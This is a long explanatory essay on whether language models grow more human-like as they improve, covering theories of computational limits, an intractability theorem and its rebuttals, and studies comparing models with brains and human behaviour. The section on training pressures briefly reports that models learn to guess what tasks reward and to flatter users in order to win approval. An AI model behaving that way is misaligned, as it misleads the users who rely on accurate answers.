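Language models already show some effects of limits. They write out intermediate steps because they can do only so much computation for each token, and they keep notes because they can work with only a limited amount of text at once. People take notes because of a similar limit, but few would write them in algebraic shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra did.

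Few machines face all three limits at once. Griffiths points out that a person, seen as a piece of engineering, is very unusual because it carries its own power supply and does a wide range of tasks in real time without outside control. Engineers can usually avoid at least one of these requirements. His best example of an exception is a space probe. A probe near Saturn has little power and a slow connection, and it has to wait more than two hours for an answer from Earth. A household robot also has to act in real time, but its maker could copy what it learned to every other robot overnight.

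The three limits can't fully explain human intelligence because all animals have them, as Griffiths acknowledges. A gazelle has a short life and only one brain, which it cannot copy, but gazelles have not developed formal teaching. Giving a machine human limits would not guarantee human abilities. The theory is more useful for explaining why a developer might not need to copy an ability than for predicting which abilities a machine will have.

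### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers study "the space of possible minds" instead of arguing about where to draw a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. If there are many kinds of mind, a machine can become less like a pocket calculator without becoming more like a person.

Karpathy thinks all animals, including humans, occupy a small part of the space of possible minds because similar pressures shaped them. Language models differ from brains in their hardware and in how they learn, but he considers the difference in pressures more important because it determines what each kind of mind becomes in the long run.

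| Pressure on animals | Result | Pressure on language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving in a dangerous physical world | Self-preservation, fear, anger, disgust | Predicting human text | Imitation of many kinds of writer |
| Competing to reproduce | Drives for power and status | Earning rewards on set tasks | Guessing what a task rewards |
| Living in groups | Understanding others, bonds, alliances | Winning users' approval | Flattery |
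| Facing many tasks where failure can mean death | Broad competence | Facing tasks where failure is not fatal | Uneven abilities |

The letter-counting and concentration mistakes in Griffiths's *Guardian* essay are side effects of the pressure to predict text. The third row comes from what Karpathy calls commercial evolution, in which companies compare versions of a product and keep the one people use more.

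He overstates the contrast in the last row. A pigeon can't do algebra and doesn't need to. Natural selection makes animals competent at the tasks they face in their environment, which are a small share of all possible tasks.

No learner could be good at every possible task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains this with the "no free lunch" result that every learning method has the same expected error averaged over all possible tasks. Suppose someone sees the binary sequence 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the next digit. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, half continue with 1 and half with 0, so no method can do better than guessing. A method does well only if its bias suits the sequences it is given.

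Yampolskiy argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences, so a human-level machine and a generally intelligent one are different goals. On this view, the human mind is specialized but has an unusually wide range. A machine with a different bias could match that range while working differently, or be better at some tasks and worse at others.

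In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) would measure how capable a system is separately from how close its constraints are to human ones. Two systems could get the same test score but have very different senses, memories and energy budgets.

Karpathy's list is a better guide to what machines will want, if they want anything, than to how they will reason. Predicting text doesn't require hunger, and developers have no obvious reason to add it. But different pressures can lead to similar solutions when the problem is the same, as when birds and bats evolved wings separately. Similarly, anyone who adds up a bill correctly gets the same total. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks and brains also arrive at similar internal representations.

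### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Griffiths and Karpathy give reasons why developers might not make machines more human-like. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that developers could not do so, at least by training machines on data. If they are right, premise 2 is false too. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and therefore that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but they say they have proved that building one is not feasible in practice.

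They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

- Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them, with no errors in the data.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves in a sufficiently human-like way exists and fits in the available memory.
- Ingenia needs only a small but real chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

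The last condition requires very little. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours in some situation and ten of them are human-like, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time. The program has to beat 1% by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

According to their theorem, the problem is still intractable. A method is tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, *n*. For an input of 100 digits, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

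The proof relies on another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The task is to determine, from examples each labelled 0 or 1, whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. No fast method can reliably distinguish the two cases, even though they are so different.

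Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Ingenia could run it several times on the labelled examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the learning method cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture, roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check have no fast solution.

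Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will prove otherwise under rigorous testing. They also argue against building a mind piece by piece, which directly challenges the approach of removing differences one at a time. If engineers could quickly build a model of each ability and quickly combine the models, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

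Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it covers any pattern of examples that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of cryptographic functions, rather than human behaviour specifically. The theorem shows that no method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour has much more structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a machine can't learn human behaviour.

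Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work just as well with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" in place of "human behaviour". But networks have been labelling those photographs successfully since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that a machine cannot learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

Iris van Rooij stresses that the theorem covers only patterns that a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these still include many that no human would produce, such as strings of gibberish. Someone might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every procedure in their heads. If they use paper, the training data could include their working, which may make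 the procedure easier to learn. And nobody expects a machine to predict a cipher's output without the secret key.

Guerzhoy's main objection is convincing. Children learn human behaviour from examples, with the help of an evolved bias. The theorem doesn't rule this out, for children or for a machine that learns the same way, because neither has to learn every possible pattern. Language models also meet the theorem's low standard of doing better than chance on ordinary text, because a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would hardly ever make sense. They may still fail rigorous tests of human-likeness while doing far better than chance.

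Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves machines can learn to think as people do, and that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias.

His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the history of life. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the conjecture behind the proof is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is less persuasive as an answer to the theorem, which concerns learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such examples, was not directed at producing humans in particular, and had billions of years.

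### What pulls machines towards people

The theorem doesn't settle the matter, so a lot depends on what developers have reason to do. At least four pressures push them towards more human-like machines, though each affects different things.

Training on human text passes some effects of human limits on to models. Textbooks break proofs into steps because readers can keep only a few things in mind, and guides to the Rubik's cube teach one stage at a time. A model that learns from them can pick up human subgoals whether or not it needs them, while a Go program that learns only by playing against itself cannot. Pretraining therefore removes many differences between models and people in knowledge and ways of speaking, and some in how they divide up problems. It does much less to remove differences in what people rarely write down, such as how to keep one's balance on a wet floor. Its influence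 on reasoning may also weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, which can reward a right answer however the model reached it.

Another reason to make machines more human-like is that **users want to understand them**. Csaky thinks many of today's failures are hard to anticipate because the systems learned under unusual conditions. A pharmacist knows that a tired colleague might read 15 as 50, so she can check for that, but she doesn't know where to look for mistakes that no colleague would make. Developers could meet much of this demand with clear explanations and warnings, as a chess coach can explain a computer's move without playing like a computer. This would remove a difference in communication, but it would only compensate for the difference in reasoning. Designing for users' approval can even reduce their understanding if they prefer flattering answers to accurate ones.

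Work designed for people gives developers a strong reason to remove the differences in lasting memory and physical skill. A new employee might get a short introduction and a few examples, and her manager will expect her to remember them next month. Her job may also involve climbing stairs and opening doors. A machine that can do all this can take over the job without anyone reorganising it. However, people do reorganise work when that is cheaper. A dishwasher has no hands, so people load it, and companies whose machines do most of the paperwork can replace forms with direct exchanges of data. The pressure to remove these differences should therefore last longest where changes are expensive, such as in old hospitals and private homes.

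**The cost of data and computation** may change how machines reason more than the other pressures do, because it imposes limits of the kind Griffiths describes. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues argue in *Less is More* (2025) that the brain's limits forced it to find compact descriptions of the world. They cite as evidence neurons that respond to a pattern such as ABAB regardless of which sounds or movements make it up.

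In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million, so a list of moves soon becomes too long to store. But one rule works for any number of discs: move all but the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. A developer who pays for memory will prefer a system that finds this rule. One who pays for every step of reasoning will want a system that saves its effort for hard problems, as people often do.

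Cost puts less pressure on developers to make pretraining as efficient as a child's learning, because they can train a model once and copy it, while each child has to learn to talk separately. If a training run costs $1 billion and 100 million people use the model, each user's share is only $10. The pressure is greater for anything the model has to learn separately for each user, because that cost isn't shared.

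Of the advantages machines have over humans, developers have the least reason to give up the ability to copy skills from one machine to another. If one machine learns to spot a rare disease, a thousand others could have the same skill by the next day, and nobody would replace that with teaching each machine separately. Teaching would be useful where laws or trade secrets stop machines from sharing data. For example, two hospitals that can't exchange patient records might still let their machines pass on general lessons in words.

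## Do better models become more like people?

Some of these pressures make machines more human-like and others do not, so theory alone isn't enough to predict what will happen, but both sides of the argument make predictions that can be measured. If models get better because engineers are removing their differences from people, the most capable models should resemble people most. If Griffiths is right that people and machines solve problems differently because they face different limits, the resemblance should eventually stop growing or even shrink. Researchers have looked for this resemblance in models' internal activity, brain recordings and behaviour.

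### Comparing networks by their neighbours

A network's representation of a picture or a sentence is the pattern of internal activity that the input produces, which researchers write as a list of numbers. To compare two networks, they check whether items with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

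A researcher could give a vision model six photographs and a language model their captions. For each captioned photograph, the researcher finds its two nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many are the same.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball, banana | Orange, banana | 1 of 2 |
| Orange | Basketball, lemon | Lemon, banana | 1 of 2 |
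| Banana | Lemon, tennis ball | Lemon, orange | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon, orange | Basketball, racket | 0 of 2 |
| Basketball | Orange, tennis ball | Tennis ball, racket | 1 of 2 |
| Racket | Tennis ball, basketball | Tennis ball, basketball | 2 of 2 |

In this invented example, the vision model picks neighbours mostly by colour and shape, and the language model picks them by topic. They share 6 of the 12 neighbours, so their score is 0.5. Two models that picked neighbours at random would score 0.4 on average, because there are only five other items to choose from. Shuffling the captions among the photographs would still give a score of 0.5 or more three times in ten. A similarity score therefore means little until researchers know what score chance would produce.

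### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure with ten neighbours instead of two. They hypothesize that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that world.

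They first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. Then they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

Their main explanation is that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell lemons from bananas can use shape alone, but if it also has to tell lemons from limes, it needs colour. Very capable general networks should therefore have similar representations. Brains have to deal with the same world, so on this view machines should also become more like brains as they improve, even if nobody tries to make them human-like.

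The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike without being more alike. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once. If each item's list of numbers is long and there are few items, even unrelated networks get a positive score, and larger models usually have longer lists. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two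 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which picture and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find a score, *c*, that at most 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and treat it as the new zero. An original score of *s* becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*. In the fruit example, *c* is 0.67, so the score of 0.5 becomes zero.

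They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations between things.

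In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues point out that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items using the least total length of links, then counts how many links two models share. On this measure, too, better models were more alike.

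They then gave each shared link less weight if the models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are *d*₁ and *d*₂ after rescaling, the weight is exp(−|log(*d*₁/*d*₂)|/*τ*), where a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. Suppose one model puts the lemon twice as far from the orange as the other does. With *τ* at 1, the link has a weight of 0.5, but with *τ* at 0.01 even a 1% disagreement reduces the weight to 0.37. As You and colleagues made the test stricter, the scores fell and the advantage of better models faded. So models increasingly agree on which things are related, both nearby and overall, but they agree much less on how closely those things are related.

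In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that this pattern arises because a network represents an object roughly as a sum of its attributes, so that a lemon is yellow plus sour plus fruit. Different networks may learn the same attributes but weight them differently. Most networks would then represent lemons as similar to oranges, but the degree of similarity would vary. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models' representations match more closely for common words than for rare ones, presumably because a network learns a common word from more examples.

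### How fine is the agreement?

A photograph's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very similar to it. If only two of 1,024 captioned pictures show vehicles, a vision model and a language model will probably both pair them, however differently they represent vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. Given millions of pictures, a vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Using ten neighbours, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind continued to agree.

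Part of that drop occurs because the test gets harder, since ten neighbours are a much smaller share of 15 million items than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed steady. The models share broad categories but organise the details differently, and stronger language models and richer captions did not remove these differences.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in similarity had levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the rise continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, so the original captions may have hidden some of it. Even with better captions, a vision model and a language model are much less alike than two models of the same kind.

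Representations in different models may also affect behavior in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned these directions in a language model with those in a vision model. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one part of an image, the vision-language model named a different object there. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the representation changes the answer.

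Two models with similar representations may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found this in language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Average CKA similarity was higher between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design rather than from what they learned about the world, although uncorrected CKA scores are unreliable for comparisons.

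None of these experiments compares a model with a person. Language models have similar designs, learn from much the same internet text and come from developers who copy one another's methods, so they can resemble one another without becoming more like people. The vision networks of 2020 agreed closely with one another but shared few mistakes with people. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

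Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity doesn't even establish what the networks represent. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the network has mistaken the horse for a dog, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show which. To find out, they say, researchers need to learn how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

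Huh and colleagues do give one example that involves people. In earlier research, language models arranged colour words in a way that roughly matched people's judgements of the colours themselves, and larger models matched them more closely. The models had learned from text alone, so this supports convergence. Colour is an easy case, though, because a few properties, such as hue and brightness, capture most of its structure.

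### Language models and brain scans

Most comparisons of language models with brains use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of activity in small blocks of brain tissue. A person in the scanner reads or hears a story, and the model gets the same story as text. Researchers fit a formula that predicts the scans from the model's internal activity, then test it on parts of the story they didn't use for fitting. The correlation between the predicted and actual scans is the model's brain score.

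*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that, on the whole, larger and more capable models match brains better. In one of the studies, each doubling in model size improved the match by about the same amount. Another tested 25 models and found that training them to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6%. A later study compared models of the same size and found no significant benefit from such training.

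Some evidence in the review suggests that better models don't always become more like people. Models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age ten, matched brain scans almost as well as models trained on billions. More training made them better at predicting text but didn't improve their match to the scans.

A larger model's activity consists of more numbers, which gives the formula more to work with even if training has put nothing useful in them. To account for this, Yi-Chien Lin, Hongao Zhu and William Schuler compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and size, and measured only what training added. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

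López-Cardona and colleagues describe this result but still count the evidence as favourable overall. They judged qualitatively whether each study agreed with the hypothesis. The studies used different stories, brain regions and methods, so the review can't measure how much closer to the brain models get as they improve. The objection about size could apply to several of the studies.

### How similar are people's brains to one another?

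A comparison between models and people needs a standard, because no two brains respond identically. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) provides one for vision. It uses fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph.

They used each person's scans to learn an arrangement of the pictures that person had seen, then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's arrangement with another's. Each person's arrangement was built from different pictures, so the program had to rely on the overall shape of the arrangements. They then tested the program on 515 other pictures that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a picture, it picked the matching response from another person's 515 in 82% of cases, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing.

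They also tried to match four artificial networks to the brains. This time the program could learn from matched pairs, because the network could process the same pictures the person had seen. Even so, the best network reached only 51%, or 29% when the researchers restricted the mapping to something close to a rotation. The gap was smaller on a measure that compares the whole pattern of distances between pictures. The average correlation was 0.63 between two brains and, with the more flexible mapping, up to 0.58 between a network and a brain.

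In this experiment, people's visual responses were more like other people's than like any network's, and the size of the difference depended on the measure. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that processing every person's scans the same way may have made the brains look more alike than they are. They also didn't choose the four networks to represent different levels of ability, so the results can't show whether better networks respond more like people.

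### When accuracy and likeness part

Vision researchers have tested this with recordings from monkeys. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examine how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps primates recognise objects. For years, networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also predicted these neurons' activity better. This held up to about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks made worse predictions. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had reported a similar decline.

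Linsley and colleagues found the reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural photographs. They tested hundreds of networks from a decade of research. Of these, 111 classified objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

In the third comparison, players of an online game highlighted the parts of a picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched people less well because they relied more on features such as backgrounds and watermarks. A watermark can be a good clue if photographs of a certain product often carry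 one, but people don't recognise the product that way.

These comparisons are between different networks, not earlier and later versions of the same one, so something other than accuracy might explain the decline. Linsley and colleagues looked for such a cause, but found that neither size, training data nor basic design explained which of the more accurate networks were closer to monkeys or people.

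Training for likeness can reverse the decline. In a method called harmonization, a network learns to classify photographs and to rely on the parts that people highlighted. The resulting networks made more human-like decisions and also better predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons, although the training had used no recordings from monkeys. That makes it harder to dismiss the likeness as imitation of the training data. As with the networks that learned to favour shape over texture, the likeness came from a change in training, and ordinary progress in accuracy had not produced the same result.

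### Readers and their expectations

People slow down when they read a word they didn't expect. Researchers can measure how unexpected a word is for a language model, a quantity called surprisal, using the probability the model gives that word. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model's expectations are like a reader's, its surprisal should be high where the reader slows down.

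In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger language models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people took to read it. The larger models especially underestimated the time people spent on names. They were less like human readers in this respect because they had learned too much. A model trained on much of the internet may easily predict the surname of a minor politician, which most readers have never seen.

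Lin, Zhu and Schuler later reached a similar conclusion using models' internal activity instead of surprisal. After controlling for the length of the lists of numbers representing that activity, they found that larger models predicted both reading times and fMRI data less well. Both results concern one narrow kind of likeness, since a model could expect different words than a reader does and still understand the finished sentence in much the same way. But the results are good evidence that a model can get better at the task it was trained on while becoming less like people.

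### Common sense in 258 experiments

A larger test of behaviour gives the opposite result. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about everyday reasoning. Many of the questions, such as how much to blame each of several people who contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer. The researchers gave the same questions to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, and ran each model ten times.

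Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. A score of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in step with people's. To see how high a score is realistic, they split the human participants into two groups and compared the groups.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
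| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Average of all models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Among models with openly available weights, larger ones were closer to people on all three kinds of material. Once the researchers took size into account, newer models were no closer than older ones on text or images, and only slightly closer on video. Progress was also much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and programming, where scores approached the maximum over the same two years. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can check answers in mathematics automatically and train on the results, but can't do this with judgements of blame.

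Scores varied widely between experiments, even within the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the researchers examined most closely, was least human-like on physical reasoning, averaging 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. People can watch a tower of blocks and judge whether it will fall, but the models either don't see such scenes properly or don't reason about them as people do.

Faulty or unrepeatable experiments could also have lowered the scores, so the researchers repeated 15 of them with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini scored 0.62, so most of the experiments were repeatable and the model did differ from people. Memory of published papers doesn't seem to explain the results either. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but whether it could do so was not significantly related to how human-like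 its answers were.

A high R² is still weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. A model that rated everyone exactly twice as blameworthy as people do would score 1. The measure also ignores disagreement among people about blame, whereas a model tends to give nearly the same answer every time. To address this, the researchers asked the models to estimate the distribution of people's answers. The estimates were fairly accurate for text, but they test how well a model predicts people's judgments, which it could do without judging as people do.

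Better reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the models differ from people. Only 11 of the experiments reported people's accuracy. In these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which is not a significant difference. Gemini's answers were most like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. Wu and colleagues found no sign that superhuman models are less human-like. This doesn't contradict the findings about vision, because Gemini was not superhuman on these tasks overall, and the researchers had deliberately chosen experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible.

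### Training a model on human choices

A more direct way to make a model behave like people is to train it on their choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, which they presented in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on people's choices in psychological experiments on decision-making, memory, learning and other subjects. They described each participant's whole session in words, so the model could use the person's earlier choices to predict the next one. They kept the original weights fixed and adjusted only a small set of added ones.

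The trained model predicted choices that were not in its training data, including some from altered versions of the experiments. Binz and colleagues also reported that its internal activity had become more like human brain activity, and they presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. The brain result may be the more important one, because the model learned from people's choices and not from their brain scans.

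Da Pelo and colleagues doubt that either result reveals how people think. A model and a person doing the same task must track the same choices and rewards, so their internal activity may be similar even if they process this information differently. When the researchers analysed fMRI data, they found that models without Centaur's special training could reach a high level of similarity too.

They found that other language models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur on only one task, the two-step task, which is a standard experiment on planning. In this task, a person's first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. If the reward comes by an unusual route, someone who repeats whatever worked will make the same first choice again, while someone who understands the structure will switch to the option that usually leads to the reward.

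The comparison is convincing about the two-step task but covers little of what Centaur can do. The behavioural test used 300 human decisions, while the training data contained more than ten million. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the probability each model gave a choice by asking the same question 150 times, on a setting meant to make a model repeat its answer, so their estimates are rough. The comparison doesn't show that untrained models would match Centaur across the other experiments.

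Their broader point, that a model making the same choices as people is not evidence that it uses the same process, doesn't depend on those numbers. They propose comparing the mistakes that models and people make, and how long each takes to answer, as well as their choices. A model that slowed down on the same problems as people, without having learned to do so, would be better evidence of a shared process than one that only gave the same answers.

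### Why the trends differ

As models improve, they become more like people on some measures, and on others they become more like people and then less. In the reading-time studies, they become less like people as they grow. One explanation that fits much of the evidence is that a weak model differs from people mostly by making mistakes people wouldn't. As it improves, it makes fewer of these mistakes and becomes more human-like. Once it does a task about as well as people, further improvement has to come from clues that people don't use, as Wolff and colleagues suspected in vision, or from knowledge that people don't have. Vision networks seem to have passed that point, and so have large language models when they predict the next word. The models in CogGym had not reached it on most kinds of common sense.

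This explanation has not been shown to hold in general. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the decline began when networks reached about 70% accuracy, and nobody has shown that this is where networks start to do better than monkeys or people. The explanation also doesn't account for why the match between language models and brains levels off after 100 million words of training, when the models still have a great deal to learn.

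On some questions, it may not make sense to say a model is better than people. If a researcher asks how much blame most people would give a careless driver, the right answer is whatever most people think. A more capable model should get closer to that answer, so models could keep becoming more like people on such questions. That would make them good at predicting human judgements, which is useful for a developer whose customers want sensible advice, but they need not reach those judgements the way people do.

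Models therefore become somewhat more like people as they become more capable, but developers can't rely on this to produce a human-like mind. Training models to resemble people can make them more human-like still, and harmonization is the better precedent because the networks also improved on a measure that the training had not targeted.

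## What the remaining differences say about timing

In late 2026, language models still kept nothing they learned in use, needed far more text than a child does, and made mistakes that only partly matched human ones. People who think human-level AI is a long way off often cite differences like these, assuming that engineers have to remove them first. Only some of them have to be removed, and the history of flight shows how hard it can be to tell which in advance.

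### Engines and bird muscle

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. The sceptic lists many things that birds do and machines don't. Birds flap their wings and grow new feathers, and nobody knows how they soar long distances without flapping or steer without crashing. The optimist answers that an engine's power relative to its weight matters most, and that once engines match bird muscle, a flying machine should follow within a few years.

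The optimist would have been right, because powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had an assistant collect figures for old engines, and the motor of the Wright brothers' first plane was close to that level. Much about birds was still unknown then, and the theory of flapping flight remains incomplete. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' study of birds and their wind-tunnel experiments helped determine who flew first but not the decade in which it happened.

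More power increases the number of flying machine designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one, although it would not have made a bad design such as Leonardo da Vinci's fly. In AI, the size of a neural network and the length of its training may have the same effect. If so, human-level AI should become possible soon after developers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

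The brain is far more intricate than such a network, but Kokotajlo thinks evolution would have made it intricate whether or not intelligence requires it. The brain's intricacy is therefore hardly any evidence that intelligence does require it. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators ten times as long to catch the child. Evolution would therefore have favoured instincts and specialised circuits, which reduce the size and experience a brain needs, even if a larger, simpler brain could have done the same things.

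Kokotajlo is writing about transformative AI, AI that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did. Someone who argues for a long wait because AI lacks some property has to show that transformative AI needs that property, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after networks are big enough and train for long enough.

His example is data efficiency. Machines could be powerful even if they need far more data than people do to learn, just as planes work even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would soon die. This comparison counters a weak version of the argument, which is that powerful AI must be far off because a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled.

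Call-centre work supplies plenty of data, but running a company or leading an army doesn't. By the time a machine that learned slowly had enough experience of these jobs, the world would have changed or its mistakes would have done too much damage. Researchers have also tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but if the trend continues, even networks hundreds of times larger will still learn less from each example than people do.

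Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but isn't persuaded by it. He made up its claims to show what a good argument would look like, and some of them seem false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency, which planes turned out not to need, or about control in the air, which turned out to be easier than it looked.

### How much one precedent proves

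Kokotajlo himself considers flight weak evidence. His figure for bird muscle comes from one species, he couldn't find figures for many of the engines, and the weights for some steam engines include the whole locomotive. Flight may also be an unusual case. He would like to see a study of other inventions that have an obvious counterpart in nature.

AI's own history includes a less encouraging case, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in a passage reproduced in *Moore's Law*. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, because he thought computers would match the brain's processing power by then. In 2008, computers reached the power he had projected, but human-level AI did not arrive.

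Kokotajlo could reply that his milestone also includes a lifetime of training. Over thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds, a brain performs about 10^22 operations by Moravec's estimate of 10^13 a second, or 10^24 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10^15 a second. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the leading developers had passed 10^24 by 2023.

The optimist in Kokotajlo's dialogue allowed a few years after the milestone for working out the details, so this forecast's deadline is arriving now. This isn't a strict test, because the two estimates differ by a factor of 100 and Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure a network's size and training. Still, the abilities of the 2026 models make his milestone look much more useful than Moravec's did in 2010.

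### What birds and jets have in common

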